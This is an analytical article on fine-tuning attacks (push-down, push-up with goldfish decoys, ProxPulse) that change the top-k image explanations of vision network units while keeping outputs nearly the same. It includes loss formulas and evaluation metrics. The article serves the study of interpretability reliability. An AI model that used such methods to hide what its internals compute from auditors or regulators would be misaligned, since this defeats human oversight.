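Before the change, unit 1 looks like a dog detector and unit 2 like a fish detector. Afterwards, unit 1's top image is the goldfish and its second is the carp, so an observer would call it a fish detector. The network's outputs are the same as before.

The outputs stay the same because they depend only on the sum of the two units, and the changes to the units cancel on every image. Unit 1 changes by −4, −3, +2 and +2 on the four images, and unit 2 by +4, +3, −2 and −2. We therefore can't tell from the output how the sum is divided between the units.

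Large networks have much more room for changes like this. In AlexNet, the fifth convolutional layer passes 9,216 numbers (after pooling) to a fully connected layer of 4,096 neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of all of them. The inputs for any given image could therefore change in at least 9,216 − 4,096 = 5,120 independent directions without changing any of the sums. Not all of this room is usable, because activations after a ReLU can't go below zero. The table also changes each image's activations separately, while the creator can only change weights, which are the same for every image. But the sums don't have to stay exactly the same, because fine-tuning can also adjust the later layers to compensate, and the final outputs only need to be close to the original ones.

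The toy example shows that networks with equal outputs don't always have similar interpretations, which matters for reliability even if nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Some interpretability researchers assume that networks with the same architecture and similar performance will have similar interpretations, an idea known as universality. This may often hold for networks from ordinary training, but any similarity has to come from the way people usually train networks, since equal outputs don't guarantee it.

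### Has the old response just moved?

The toy example misleads only an interpreter who ignores unit 2. That unit now has the terrier as its top image and the spaniel second, as unit 1 did before, so an interpreter who looks at both units will still find a dog detector and a fish detector, and will learn roughly what they would have learned from the original network.

Nanfack and colleagues call this the whack-a-mole problem, after the arcade game in which a mole that disappears into one hole comes up from another. The simplest case is a permutation. The order of the channels in a layer is arbitrary, so a creator could swap two channels, along with the weights the next layer applies to them, and the network's outputs would stay the same for every image. Both channel numbers would have new top images, but only because the channels had switched places.

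A creator can avoid the problem by spreading the old response thinly over many units. Add twenty more units to the toy network, each of which responds mainly to some other object, such as a teapot or a keyboard, with an activation of 9. Each responds to all four animals with an activation of 1, and the output is now the sum of all 22 units. Unit 1 changes as before, from (5, 4, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 3, 2), but unit 2 stays at (0, 0, 3, 3). The twenty extra units make up the difference:

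| Image | Change in unit 1 | Change in each extra unit | Total over twenty units | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | −4 | +0.2 | +4 | 0 |
| Spaniel | −3 | +0.15 | +3 | 0 |
| Goldfish | +2 | −0.1 | −2 | 0 |
| Carp | +2 | −0.1 | −2 | 0 |

The extra units now respond to the terrier with 1.2 and to the goldfish with 0.9, but they still respond to a teapot or a keyboard with 9, so their top images haven't changed. No unit has a dog as its top image any more. The layer still separates dogs from fish as well as the output requires, but it now does so partly through small differences across twenty units, which top-k images don't show.

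Whether a real manipulation moves a response or spreads it therefore has to be tested. Nanfack and colleagues compare a channel's old top images with the new top images of every other channel in the layer and find the closest match. Some channels had near-duplicates from the start, so the researchers divide the similarity of this match by that of the closest match in the original network. A ratio well above 1 would suggest that another channel had taken over the old response. They found little sign of this.

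### Two losses in one objective

Training minimizes a number called the loss, which measures how far the network is from what the trainer wants. The creator in this scenario wants two things, so Nanfack and colleagues minimize a weighted sum of two losses:

α · L_A + (1 − α) · L_M

L_A is the attack loss, which is low when the explanation has changed in the intended way. L_M is the maintain loss, which is low when the new network's outputs are close to the original's. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0, the attack loss has no effect, and training only keeps the outputs close to the original's. Training could ruin the classifier at α = 1, because the maintain loss then has no effect. In between, each training step adjusts the network's weights to lower the weighted sum of the two losses, so the creator accepts some damage to the outputs in exchange for a bigger change in the top images.

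The maintain loss uses a technique called distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another. Here the original network, with its weights frozen, is the model to copy. For a single image, let p be the original network's probabilities for the classes and q the new network's. The loss is their cross-entropy:

L_M = −Σ p_c · log q_c, summed over the classes c

Suppose there are only three classes, and the original network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for "tabby cat", 0.2 for "lynx" and 0.1 for "sofa". If the new network gives the same probabilities, the loss is 0.80. This is the lowest possible value for that photograph, and it isn't zero because the original network didn't give any class a probability of 1. If the new network swaps the probabilities for "lynx" and "sofa", the loss rises to 0.87. If it swaps "tabby cat" and "lynx", which changes the answer,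 the loss is 1.43.

This formula doesn't use the correct label. If the photograph shows a lynx, the loss is still lowest when the network gives "tabby cat" a probability of 0.7. Heo and colleagues instead used the ordinary classification loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. If that class is "tabby cat", the ordinary loss is 0.36 both for the original network and for the one that swaps "lynx" and "sofa". A network trained with this loss can be as accurate as before but make different mistakes. Distillation is stricter because it also preserves the original network's mistakes and confidence, including any bias in its outputs. This makes the manipulation harder to notice for someone who has kept some of the original network's answers.

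However, the maintain loss doesn't restrict what happens inside the network. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter loss for its attack on synthetic images. This loss penalizes changes to the activations of the manipulated feature and its whole layer on a sample of training images. An attack on top-k images can't keep activations fixed in this way, because a unit's top images change only if its activations on photographs in the probe dataset change.

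### Pushing the old images down

Nanfack and colleagues use two attack losses to change the top images. Both use a_j(x), the squared norm of channel j's map for image x, which the researchers also use to rank the images.

The push-down loss is

L_A = Σ_j Σ_x a_j(x), for x in T_j

T_j is the set of images that activated channel j most in the original network. The creator compiles these sets before fine-tuning and doesn't update them. The inner sum adds up the squared norms of one channel's activations on its former top images, and the outer sum adds these totals across all channels in the layer. Since squared norms can't be negative, the loss reaches zero only if every channel is inactive on all its former top images.

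With ten images for each of 256 channels, the sum has 2,560 terms, so the push-down loss depends directly on only about one in 130,000 of the channels' activations on the ImageNet training set. It doesn't specify which images should replace the old ones or what should happen to the rest of the ranking.

Because the loss includes only the listed images, the attack could succeed only in a trivial sense. For example, a channel might respond to dog faces and have thousands of them near the top of its ranking. If training lowered the activation on only the ten listed photographs, the images ranked eleventh to twentieth would replace them, and the new top ten would still be dog faces. To change the explanation, training must also lower the activation on similar images that the loss doesn't include. There is some reason to expect this, since a weight change that lowers the response to ten dog faces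 will often lower it for others. But the loss doesn't guarantee it, so an experimenter has to check what the new images show as well as whether they are new.

### Pushing chosen images up

The push-up loss lets the creator choose the replacements, which the researchers call decoys. In their main example, the decoys are photographs of goldfish, and the aim is to make them the top images for every channel in the layer. If this succeeds completely, every channel gets the same explanation, so the top images no longer help tell the channels apart.

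The loss compares every decoy d with every training image x:

L_A = Σ_j Σ_d Σ_x [a_j(x) − a_j(d)]₊

The brackets with a plus sign denote a hinge function, which keeps a number if it is positive and replaces it with zero otherwise. When a training image activates the channel more than a decoy does, the term equals the gap between their activations. Once the decoy's activation matches the training image's, the term is zero, and raising the decoy's activation further doesn't lower it.

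Take one channel, one goldfish decoy with a squared norm of 20, and three training images: a peacock with 50, a parrot with 30 and a bell pepper with 12. The loss is

[50 − 20]₊ + [30 − 20]₊ + [12 − 20]₊ = 30 + 10 + 0 = 40

The bell pepper adds nothing to the loss because it already ranks below the goldfish. Raising the goldfish from 20 to 30 halves the loss to 20, since the peacock's term falls to 20 and the parrot's to zero. Lowering the peacock from 50 to 30 also brings the loss to 20, but it takes twice as large a change because the peacock appears in only one positive term, while the goldfish appears in two. With over a million training images, a single decoy can appear in hundreds of thousands of positive terms for one channel, whereas a training image appears in at most one per decoy. The loss therefore falls fastest when training raises the decoys, although lowering the images above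 them also helps.

The push-up loss is stricter than it needs to be. It reaches zero only when every decoy activates every channel at least as much as every other training image does. But an interpreter who looks at a channel's top ten images will see only goldfish once ten decoys outrank all the non-decoy images, however low the remaining decoys rank. The manipulation can therefore fool the interpreter completely while the loss is still well above zero.

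The choice of the squared norm also matters more here than it does for push-down. A complete push-down would make a map's squared norm zero, which makes its maximum and mean zero too, so it would work whichever of those rules the interpreter used. But a decoy with the highest squared norm may not have the highest maximum, as in the earlier example of the brick wall and the street lamp. An interpreter who ranks images by a different rule from the creator's could therefore see fewer goldfish, though we can't tell how many fewer from the formula alone.

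### One channel or a whole layer

The push-down attack is easy if the target is a single channel. The creator can set all the channel's weights to zero, which makes it inactive on every image and brings the attack loss to exactly zero. Removing one channel out of 256 barely affects the network's accuracy, which fell by only 0.2% when Nanfack and colleagues removed channel 0 of the layer.

Setting a channel to zero would be a poor deception, because every image would tie at zero and the interpreter would notice that the channel is dead. Fine-tuning a single channel works better. The new top images look like an ordinary explanation, and the network loses even less accuracy. But success on one channel shows little about how closely the top images are tied to the network's behavior, because a network that can do without a channel can also tolerate almost any change to it.

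Attacking every channel of the layer at once is a much better test. In AlexNet, all information about the image reaches the later layers through the fifth convolutional layer. If all its channels were zero for every image, the later layers would always get the same input and the network would always give the same answer. With 1,000 equally common classes, its accuracy would be 0.1%. So the channels must still carry enough information to separate the classes, even as each stops responding to the images that used to activate it most.

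Nanfack and colleagues conclude that the attack on a whole layer has no trivial solution. They are right that setting the weights to zero doesn't work, but other changes, such as the permutation described above, can lower the push-down loss without hiding anything. In the toy network with two units, count only the top image for each unit and take the goldfish as unit 2's (it ties with the carp). The push-down loss is then 5² + 3² = 34. Swapping the two units changes unit 1's activation on the terrier to 0 and unit 2's on the goldfish to 1, so the loss falls to 1. But someone who looks at both units will see the same two sets of top images as before. Swapping doesn't lower the push-up loss, because that loss uses the same decoys for every channel, so reordering the channels leaves the total unchanged.

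The other way is to change the scale of the activations. The paper doesn't discuss this, but it follows from the formulas. In a ReLU network such as AlexNet, a creator can divide a layer's weights and biases by 10 and multiply the next layer's weights by 10. Every activation in the first of these layers is then a tenth of what it was, and every squared norm is a hundredth, so the push-down loss and the push-up loss both fall by 99%. The network's outputs and the order of the images in every channel stay the same.

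Nothing suggests that fine-tuning mainly works this way, but the example shows that a low attack loss isn't evidence that the attack has worked. To find out, an experimenter has to rank the images again with the new weights, compare the content of the new top-k images with that of the old ones, and search the other channels for the old response.

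## How far did the images change in the experiments?

Push-down replaced all or nearly all of the top five training images in the AlexNet channels that Nanfack and colleagues show, and it reduced the network's accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points. Push-up put goldfish among the top images of most but not all channels. There is weaker evidence that the changes extend to photographs the attack didn't use, and that no other channel took over the old responses.

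### Measuring the order of the images

The researchers use one score for the order of the images and another for the content of the top ones. Kendall-τ is the score for order. It ranks a large set of ImageNet photographs by a channel's activation before and after the attack, then goes through every possible pair of photographs. If C pairs are in the same order both times and D pairs have switched, then

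τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Suppose a channel used to rank five images as daisy, corn, wig, drum, teapot, and now ranks them as drum, daisy, corn, wig, teapot. The drum has overtaken three images, so three of the ten pairs have switched order and seven have not, which gives a Kendall's τ of (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Identical orders give 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and two unrelated orders give about 0. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that switched is (1 − τ)/2.

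τ counts every pair of images equally, so it barely changes when only the top of the ranking does. Suppose a channel ranks 10,000 images, and its top ten move to the bottom while the order otherwise stays the same. Each of the ten now ranks below 9,990 images that it used to beat, so 99,900 of the 49,995,000 pairs have switched, or 0.2%. All ten images in the channel's explanation have been replaced, but τ is still about 0.996 out of a maximum of 1.

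A high τ therefore doesn't show that an attack failed, while a low τ means that training reordered far more images than it needed to. Push-down on AlexNet's fifth layer gave an average τ of 0.530, so 23.5% of pairs switched, about 118 times as many as in the example. Moving the top 13.6% of images (1,360 out of 10,000) to the bottom would give the same τ.

Nanfack and colleagues describe values of 0.575 and 0.639 in two channels as relatively high, and conclude that the order of the images hasn't changed severely. That seems too generous, since about 21% and 18% of pairs switched in those channels. (Whether a channel that has changed this much is still the same detector is a separate question.)

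### Measuring the content of the top images

CLIP-δ compares the top images themselves, using CLIP's embeddings. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. For one channel,

CLIP-δ = (S_same − S_new) / S_other

S_same is the average similarity of the channel's old top images to one another, S_new is their average similarity to the channel's new top images, and S_other is their average similarity to the old top images of the layer's other channels. CLIP-δ is S_same minus S_new, divided by S_other to provide a scale. If S_same is 0.80, S_new is 0.65 and S_other is 0.60, then CLIP-δ is (0.80 − 0.65)/0.60 = 0.25.

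The highest CLIP-δ a channel is likely to reach depends on how similar its images were to one another before the attack. Suppose the new images for our invented channel are no more like the old ones than another channel's images would be. Then S_new is also 0.60, and CLIP-δ is 0.20/0.60 = 0.33. For this channel, 0.33 means that the old subject has gone completely, and 0.25 means that it has mostly gone. But if S_same had been only 0.66, losing the subject completely would give just 0.10. The paper doesn't discuss this dependence, which makes CLIP-δ hard to compare between layers.

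Neither score counts how many of the original top images remain in the list. Bareeva and colleagues measure this overlap for their own attack with the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of images in both top-100 lists by the number in at least one. The same measure for push-down and push-up would be easier to interpret than either average score.

### Results by layer and network

The table shows averages over all the channels in a layer. The attack in each row targeted the whole layer at once. The column for switched pairs follows from τ.

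| Network and layer | Training | CLIP-δ | Kendall-τ | Pairs switched | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, layer 5 | Fine-tuning without an attack | 0.001 | 0.969 | 1.6% | 56.5% |
| AlexNet, layer 5 | Push-down | 0.249 | 0.530 | 23.5% | 56.2% |
| AlexNet, layer 5 | Push-up | 0.150 | 0.654 | 17.3% | 56.3% |
| AlexNet, layer 4 | Push-down | 0.205 | 0.548 | 22.6% | 56.2% |
| AlexNet, layer 3 | Push-down | 0.127 | 0.573 | 21.4% | 56.1% |
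| AlexNet, layer 2 | Push-down | 0.056 | 0.612 | 19.4% | 56.3% |
| AlexNet, layer 1 | Push-down | 0.043 | 0.682 | 15.9% | 56.1% |
| EfficientNet, late layer | Push-down | 0.262 | 0.503 | 24.9% | 77.5% |

The first row is a control in which the researchers trained AlexNet with the maintain loss alone. Its top images hardly changed, so any large change in the other rows must come from the attack loss. The control also confirms that τ is a poor measure of change in the top images. Fine-tuning without the attack loss switched the order of 1.6% of pairs, nearly eight times as many as an attack that only moved the top ten images to the bottom.

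Accuracy stayed within about half a point because the researchers adjusted the weight of the attack loss during training, reducing it if accuracy had fallen too far and raising it if accuracy had barely moved. The experiments therefore show how much the explanations can change when accuracy is kept in that range. The maintain loss also ended close to its starting value, which suggests that the network's individual answers stayed similar, not just the percentage of correct ones.

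EfficientNet, a convolutional network from 2019, is the only other network in the table. It is much more accurate than AlexNet, and its top images changed about as much as AlexNet's. Nanfack and colleagues report similar findings for ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, but the main paper gives no scores for them.

### Three channels before and after push-down

Averages don't tell a reader what an interpreter would see. For three channels of AlexNet's fifth layer, the paper gives the ImageNet labels of the top five training images:

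| Channel | Top five before | Top five after | CLIP-δ | Kendall-τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | mosque, cocktail shaker, stupa, teapot, mosque | binoculars, tripod, soap dispenser, beer bottle, mortarboard | 0.238 | 0.575 |
| 170 | peacock (four times), bell pepper | green mamba, green snake, police van, tree frog, green mamba | 0.181 | 0.639 |
| 9 | Yorkshire terrier, file, Norfolk terrier, Norwich terrier, chiffonier | barrel, rain barrel, space heater, rain barrel, saltshaker | 0.447 | 0.072 |

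Channel 9 changed most. Someone who saw the three terriers before the attack would probably have called it a dog detector, but afterward they would call it a barrel detector. A τ of 0.072 means that the new order of the images is almost unrelated to the old one. The result for channel 170 is less clear. All five images are new, but an observer who had noticed the green in the peacocks and the pepper might notice it again in the snakes and the frog, and so explain the channel the same way.

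In the paper's 2023 preprint, Nanfack and colleagues also examined ten randomly chosen channels and found that none of the original top five images remained in the top five. In some channels, such as 102 and 132, the old and new images had no classes in common. In others, such as 227 and 254, the new images were usually from similar classes, and the CLIP-δ scores were low.

The attack on a single channel changed the order of the images even more. Its τ was −0.030, so the old and new orders were unrelated, and accuracy fell by only 0.04 points. This fits the idea that the rest of the layer limits how much each channel can change when all of them have to change together. CLIP-δ was only 0.144, even though images of different subjects had replaced all the top images shown. A modest CLIP-δ can therefore occur even when the explanation changes completely.

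### Why early layers change less

Both scores show less change in earlier layers. Nanfack and colleagues also found the early layers harder to attack during training. The attack loss fell quickly and almost steadily for layers 4 and 5, but not for the first three.

One of their explanations is that an early layer has fewer weights before it to adjust. A channel in the first layer applies one small filter directly to the pixels. If that filter detects vertical edges, training can lower its response to ten photographs full of vertical edges only by changing the filter or its threshold, which also changes its response to every other vertical edge in the dataset. A channel in the fifth layer depends on four earlier layers as well as its own filters, so training has many more ways to lower its response to some images while keeping it for others.

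They also suggest that the early filters must together extract basic information such as edges, colours and textures. If the first layer stops passing on information about fine texture, no later layer can recover it, and performance on every class that depends on texture gets worse. The maintain loss then pushes the filters back towards what they were.

Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't test them separately, and the difference between layers may be smaller than CLIP-δ suggests. From the fifth layer to the first, CLIP-δ falls by a factor of almost six, from 0.249 to 0.043, while the share of switched pairs falls only from 23.5% to 15.9%. One likely reason is the limit on CLIP-δ described above. The photographs that best activate an edge detector may show a fence, a zebra and a bookshelf, which have low CLIP similarity to one another. Swapping them for three other striped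 things can't lower their similarity much, and an interpreter might well give the channel the same name.

A follow-up paper gives some support to this. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, introduce an attack called ProxPulse, designed to change synthetic visualizations as well as top images. It raises a layer's activations on two chosen photographs and on slightly altered versions of them. Its effect on the top images is measurable with the same two scores:

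| Network and layer | CLIP-δ | Kendall-τ | Pairs switched | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, layer 5 | 0.364 | 0.746 | 12.7% | 56.5% | 56.0% |
| AlexNet, layer 4 | 0.282 | −0.276 | 63.8% | 56.5% | 55.7% |
| ResNet-50, early layer | 0.126 | −0.377 | 68.9% | 80.3% | 79.6% |

In the early layer of ResNet-50, more than two thirds of the pairs switched, so the new order is closer to the reverse of the old order than to the old order. The network still lost only 0.7 points of accuracy, so early layers can evidently tolerate a great deal of reordering, at least in this network and with this attack. Yet CLIP-δ is only 0.126, about the same as for push-down on AlexNet's third layer.

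In the first row, ProxPulse changed the content of the top images in AlexNet's fifth layer more than push-down did, but switched only about half as many pairs. So the top images can change a lot without a large change in the ranking, as we would expect from the example with ten images out of 10,000.

### Goldfish in the top images

In the push-up attack on AlexNet's fifth layer, Nanfack and colleagues used 100 random photographs of goldfish as decoys. Channel 43 originally responded most to a daisy, some corn and several small dogs. After the attack, its top six images were five goldfish and a wig. Channel 170, which had responded most to peacocks, ended up with five goldfish and one remaining peacock.

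The manipulation didn't work on every channel. The preprint shows the top images of ten randomly chosen channels, and those of channels 15 and 23 include no goldfish. In six of the other eight, goldfish are the most common class in the top five, and in some, such as channel 125, all five images are goldfish. The push-up loss adds up the errors of all the channels, so training can lower the total a lot while leaving channels where goldfish are hard to promote as they were.

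The attack did better in a second random sample of ten channels, where every top five included at least one goldfish. If the two samples don't overlap, the attack failed in two channels out of 20. A sample that small is compatible with a failure rate between about 1% and 32%, or between 3 and 81 of the layer's 256 channels. The researchers don't give a count for the whole layer, although a program could easily produce one by checking the labels of the top images.

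It would also be more informative than CLIP-δ, which is only 0.070 for channel 170, although an observer would change the label from "peacock" to "goldfish". The score may cover more images than the six displayed, but it is still a poor guide to what a person would conclude. Across the layer, push-up has a lower CLIP-δ than push-down. That makes sense, because push-up doesn't have to remove the old images, and a channel with two goldfish and eight of its old images satisfies part of the loss.

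The attack also promoted other images that have something in common with goldfish. The channels have therefore become more responsive to some features that goldfish share with other things, and the weights have not simply memorized 100 photographs.

### Photographs the attack didn't use

The results so far come from the ImageNet training set, which contains the images whose activations the attack loss raised or lowered. Someone interpreting the model might search other photographs, where the original explanation could still appear.

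Nanfack and colleagues checked this with the ImageNet validation set, and the published paper reports the same change in meaning there. The preprint's detailed results for push-down are more modest. In each of ten randomly chosen channels, at least one of the original top five validation images dropped out of the top five, and in most channels a different image ranked first. All five images changed in channels with low τ and high CLIP-δ, such as 37 and 50.

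The "at least one of five" criterion is weak because four of the five old images can remain, in which case an interpreter would probably give the channel the same name as before. Ordinary fine-tuning might sometimes meet it too. It switched 1.6% of pairs in the control, and if the fifth and sixth images have nearly equal activations, a tiny change in the weights is enough to swap them. The preprint doesn't report how often channels met the criterion on validation images without an attack. Its results suggest that push-down affects images outside the attack loss, since whole sets of five changed in some channels, but they don't show that an interpreter with fresh photographs would usually get a new explanation.

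Push-up transferred better than push-down. In a sample of ten channels, each had at least one goldfish in its top five on the validation set, and the number of goldfish was similar to the number on the training set. These goldfish weren't among the 100 decoys, so the channels must have become more responsive to goldfish in general. This is easier to achieve than push-down because AlexNet already computes a signal for goldfish to classify them, and training can strengthen that signal.

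Both datasets come from ImageNet, though, and the experiments don't test other kinds of picture.

### Did other channels take over the old responses?

Nanfack and colleagues measure the whack-a-mole problem with two ratios, one based on CLIP and the other on Kendall-τ. For channel j, the CLIP version is

CLIP-W = (highest similarity between j's old top images and another channel's new ones) / (highest similarity between j's old top images and another channel's old ones)

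Suppose the closest other channel had a similarity of 0.75 to channel j before the attack, and the closest one afterwards has 0.72. Then CLIP-W is 0.72/0.75 = 0.96, and no other channel matches j better than the closest one did before. If all of j's old top images had become another channel's top images, the numerator would be S_same, the similarity of those images to one another. With the earlier value of 0.80 for S_same, CLIP-W would be 1.07.

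The averages after push-down and push-up range from 0.962 to 0.996, and the control's average is 0.999. This is evidence against the simplest kind of whack-a-mole, in which the channels of a layer swap top images. It is weaker evidence against swaps that involve only a few channels. With the invented numbers above, if the top images of ten of 256 channels had moved completely to other channels and the rest scored 0.96, the average would rise only to 0.964. The researchers therefore also plotted the numerator and denominator for each channel. The similarity after the attack was usually lower than before, and where it was higher, the difference was small.

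The second ratio, Kendall-τ-W, uses the rank correlation between whole orderings instead of the similarity between top images. If the highest correlation between j's old ordering and any other channel's ordering was 0.30 before the attack and 0.15 after it, the ratio is 0.5. An unchanged network always scores 1, because the numerator and denominator are equal.

The reported values don't fit the preprint's definition. The control network kept nearly all its orderings, so it should score close to 1, but it scores 0.058. EfficientNet's average is −0.145, which would mean that the best match among all the other channels was typically negatively correlated. The numbers seem to come from some other calculation and can't safely be treated as ratios. A comparison within AlexNet's fifth layer may still be useful. The score there is 0.058 for the control, 0.048 for push-down and 0.011 for push-up,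 so it didn't rise under either attack. In the first layer it is 0.302, which the researchers attribute to channels that were already redundant, but they report no control for that layer.

They also looked at individual channels. After push-down, no other channel's top images looked like the old ones of channel 2, and they report that this was true of most channels. They deliberately picked channel 193 as a hard case. Its old top images resembled the new top images of channel 163. But channel 90 had been just as similar to channel 193 in the original network, and the CLIP-W score was 0.991, so they concluded that the layer had merely kept an existing near-duplicate.

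This is reasonable if the question is whether the attack created a new copy. But an interpreter who looked through all 256 channels would find images like those of channel 193, whether the duplicate was old or new. The ratio would also stay near 1 if the response had moved to channel 163 while channel 90 changed into something else. If the goal is to hide what a layer detects, the similarity that remains after the attack matters more than its ratio to the similarity before.

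The comparison also covers only one layer. Push-down on the fifth layer can change the weights of other layers too, but neither score would detect a dog-face response that had become more prominent in the fourth layer. Nanfack and colleagues claim only that there is little to no evidence of whack-a-mole. They add that their scores may be imperfect, because checking them would require somebody to inspect every channel and decide which ones correspond.

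### Replications and newer networks

As of October 2026, no other group seems to have published a replication of push-down or push-up. In the 2025 version of their paper, Bareeva and colleagues cite the result as showing that top images can be "arbitrarily manipulated" through fine-tuning. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports, given the two channels without goldfish and the modest results on validation images.

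They reran ProxPulse on ResNet-50, and it reduced accuracy much more than in the original experiments. They targeted the output neuron for the class "wolf spider" and used a photograph of a Dalmatian as the image to promote. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.0% with a very small weight on the attack loss and to 58.5% with a larger one. In the follow-up paper, Nanfack and colleagues report drops of less than one point on every network, including 0.4 points for DenseNet-201 and almost nothing for ResNet-152.

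The two sets of results are compatible. An output neuron gives one of the network's answers directly, so changing it is likely to reduce accuracy more than changing a hidden channel, whose effects later layers can compensate for. Bareeva and colleagues were also comparing ProxPulse with their own method, and may have put less effort into making ProxPulse work well. Still, the small losses in the original experiments may not carry over to every unit, and anyone who tested the model would notice a loss of 7 to 18 points.

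All these experiments used old networks. AlexNet, which accounts for seven of the eight rows in the main table, dates from 2012, and EfficientNet dates from 2019. There are no published scores for push-down or push-up on a large, recent vision transformer or on the features of a sparse autoencoder. Larger networks have more weights to adjust, which should make the attack easier. But the interpreter can train a sparse autoencoder after receiving the model, so the creator wouldn't know in advance which features to manipulate.

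## Are the new images a false explanation, or has the neuron changed?

A unit's top-k images are the photographs that activate it most, so if the same search returns a different list, the unit must now rank some photographs differently. On this view, push-down and push-up changed the unit, and the new images correctly show what it now responds to most.

Bareeva and colleagues make a similar point about ProxPulse. Its maintain loss compares only the network's final outputs, so fine-tuning may have changed what the unit does as well as how it looks to an interpreter. If the unit no longer encodes its original concept, they argue, the attack may not count as manipulating the explanation alone. They suggest using top-k images as a test: if a unit's top photographs change in meaning, the unit has probably lost its function. This treats top-k images as a trustworthy measurement, although the same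 paper cites push-down and push-up as proof that they can be manipulated.

### What would make the method unreliable?

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. They show that synthetic visualization is unreliable by building a unit that responds to photographs of feathers just as an existing feather unit does, but whose synthetic visualization shows a donut.

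Nobody can do the same to top-k images if the relevant test data include the probe dataset. Let a(x) be the unit's activation on image x before the change and a′(x) its activation afterwards. If a(x) = a′(x) for every image in the probe dataset, sorting by a′ gives the same list as sorting by a. The list also stays the same if the activations change but their order doesn't. Under a strict reading of the definition, then, push-down and push-up can't be evidence against the method.

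But the definition doesn't specify which data are relevant or what counts as the same behaviour. If a hospital uses the network on X-rays and an inspector searches ImageNet for the unit's top-k images, the creator could in principle change the unit's response to ordinary photographs without changing its response to X-rays. The explanation would then change while the behaviour that matters stayed the same. The push-down and push-up experiments don't test this.

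The answer also depends on how loosely we define "the same behaviour". When only ten photographs out of 10,000 move, as in the earlier example, most people would say that the unit behaves almost as before, yet its top ten are entirely new. Geirhos and colleagues write that they could easily build a network in which the top natural images don't match what a unit usually responds to. Their method adds a component that stays at zero until the activation passes a threshold, which they set above the highest activation on any photograph. They could, for example, lower the threshold slightly so that a few chosen photographs exceed it.

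The formula printed with the definition appears to state a different condition, in which two units have the same visualization but behave differently. Top-k images easily fail this one, because in the channels where push-up works, an interpreter sees much the same goldfish images for units that do different things.

Nanfack and colleagues use a third standard. They regard an interpretation method as manipulable if its results change while the *network's* outputs stay the same. Push-down and push-up meet that standard. But the standard allows the unit itself to change, so meeting it doesn't answer the objection.

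### The unit changed, and the new images are accurate

For some channels, the best description is clearly that the neuron has changed. Channel 9's top images went from terriers to barrels, and its new ordering of the images was almost unrelated to the old one. Nothing in that result suggests that the channel still detects dogs.

Push-up also made channels more responsive to goldfish in general, which Nanfack and colleagues themselves describe as a newly imposed selectivity. So an interpreter who says that such a channel responds strongly to goldfish is right.

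The paper is inconsistent about whether a change in the channel's underlying behaviour counts for or against the attack. It measures this change with Kendall-τ, and treats a low τ in the later layers as a sign that they are easier to attack. For push-up, it treats a high τ as a sign that the channel's behaviour has been preserved even though its top images are now misleading. Either result can be a success for an attacker who only wants different images, but the lower τ is, the harder it is to claim that the new images misrepresent the channel.

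However, accurate images can mislead someone about the network. The regulator in the paper's scenario cares about channel 9 only as a way to learn how the network reaches its answers, and the network gives nearly the same answers for terriers as before. If the regulator looks through the layer, finds no dog detector and concludes that the network doesn't use information about dogs, they will be wrong, even if every list of top images is correct.

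The objection also sets a very low bar for a truthful explanation. A top-k list only records which images scored highest, so it is always correct unless the search was run incorrectly. It can't mislead anyone who takes it literally, but the label a person infers from it can be wrong. Calling a channel "a barrel detector" after seeing its top nine photographs is a prediction about thousands of others.

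### The images are right about the top and wrong about the rest

Suppose push-down has given a channel a new set of top images, all showing barrels. The table gives invented average activations for two ways this could have happened.

| Photographs | Before | After, old response gone | After, old response kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terriers | **40** | 5 | 40 |
| Barrels | 5 | **50** | **50** |
| Everything else | 10 | 10 | 10 |

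The top images could be the same in both cases, and an interpreter would call the channel a barrel detector. That is a good description if the channel has lost its old response. If it has kept that response, the channel is now polysemantic, with its original meaning the weaker one, and the interpreter will be badly wrong in expecting a low activation for a terrier.

Nanfack and colleagues favour the view that the new images are a false explanation in the case of push-up. In their caption for channels 43 and 170, they write that "much of the channel behavior is preserved" while the top images hide it. The τ values are 0.740 and 0.619, so about 13% and 19% of image pairs switched order. Channel 170 also kept a peacock in second place among the goldfish, which suggests that at least part of its old response remains.

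But a high τ is weak evidence that the important part of a channel's behaviour has survived. τ would also be 0.740 if the top 7% of a channel's images had moved to the bottom and nothing else had changed. In a training set of 1.3 million images, that 7% is about 91,000 images, which could easily include all the ones an interpreter would have used to name the channel.

A better test is whether the unit still picks out its original subject. Bareeva and colleagues measure this with a score called AUROC, which for the output unit "wolf spider" is the probability that a random photograph of a wolf spider activates the unit more than a random photograph of something else. A perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. The unit scored 1.00 both before any manipulation and after ProxPulse, even in the version that reduced the network's accuracy to 58.5%. Bareeva and colleagues suspected that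 ProxPulse might destroy a unit's function, but their measurement shows no sign of this for this unit.

AUROC has the same blind spot as τ, because it gives no special weight to the top of the ranking. ImageNet's validation set has 50 wolf spiders and 49,950 other photographs. If ten of the others outranked every spider, the top ten would contain no spiders at all, but AUROC would be

1 − 10/49,950 ≈ 0.9998

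which rounds to 1.00. It would still round to 1.00 if 249 other photographs came first. A unit can therefore be an excellent spider detector by this measure while its top-k images suggest that it detects something else.

The same paper contains a small real example of this. After Bareeva and colleagues used their attack to make the synthetic visualization of the wolf spider unit look like a Dalmatian, a Dalmatian also became the unit's top test photograph. It was the only Dalmatian in the top 100, and AUROC was still 1.00. An interpreter using k = 1 would have named the wrong animal, while one using k = 9 would probably have dismissed the dog as an oddity.

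Ordinary units can mislead people in the same way, as the earlier example of cats and cars showed. An attacker makes the problem worse by choosing which meaning the top images show. In an ordinary network, the strongest response is likely to have something to do with the task, whereas a push-up attack can put goldfish at the top of a channel just because the attacker wanted them there.

### Similar networks can have different units

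Perhaps the more important result is that an interpreter would describe many channels in AlexNet's fifth layer differently before and after push-down, even though the two networks give similar answers. This holds whether the old responses have disappeared or are only hidden.

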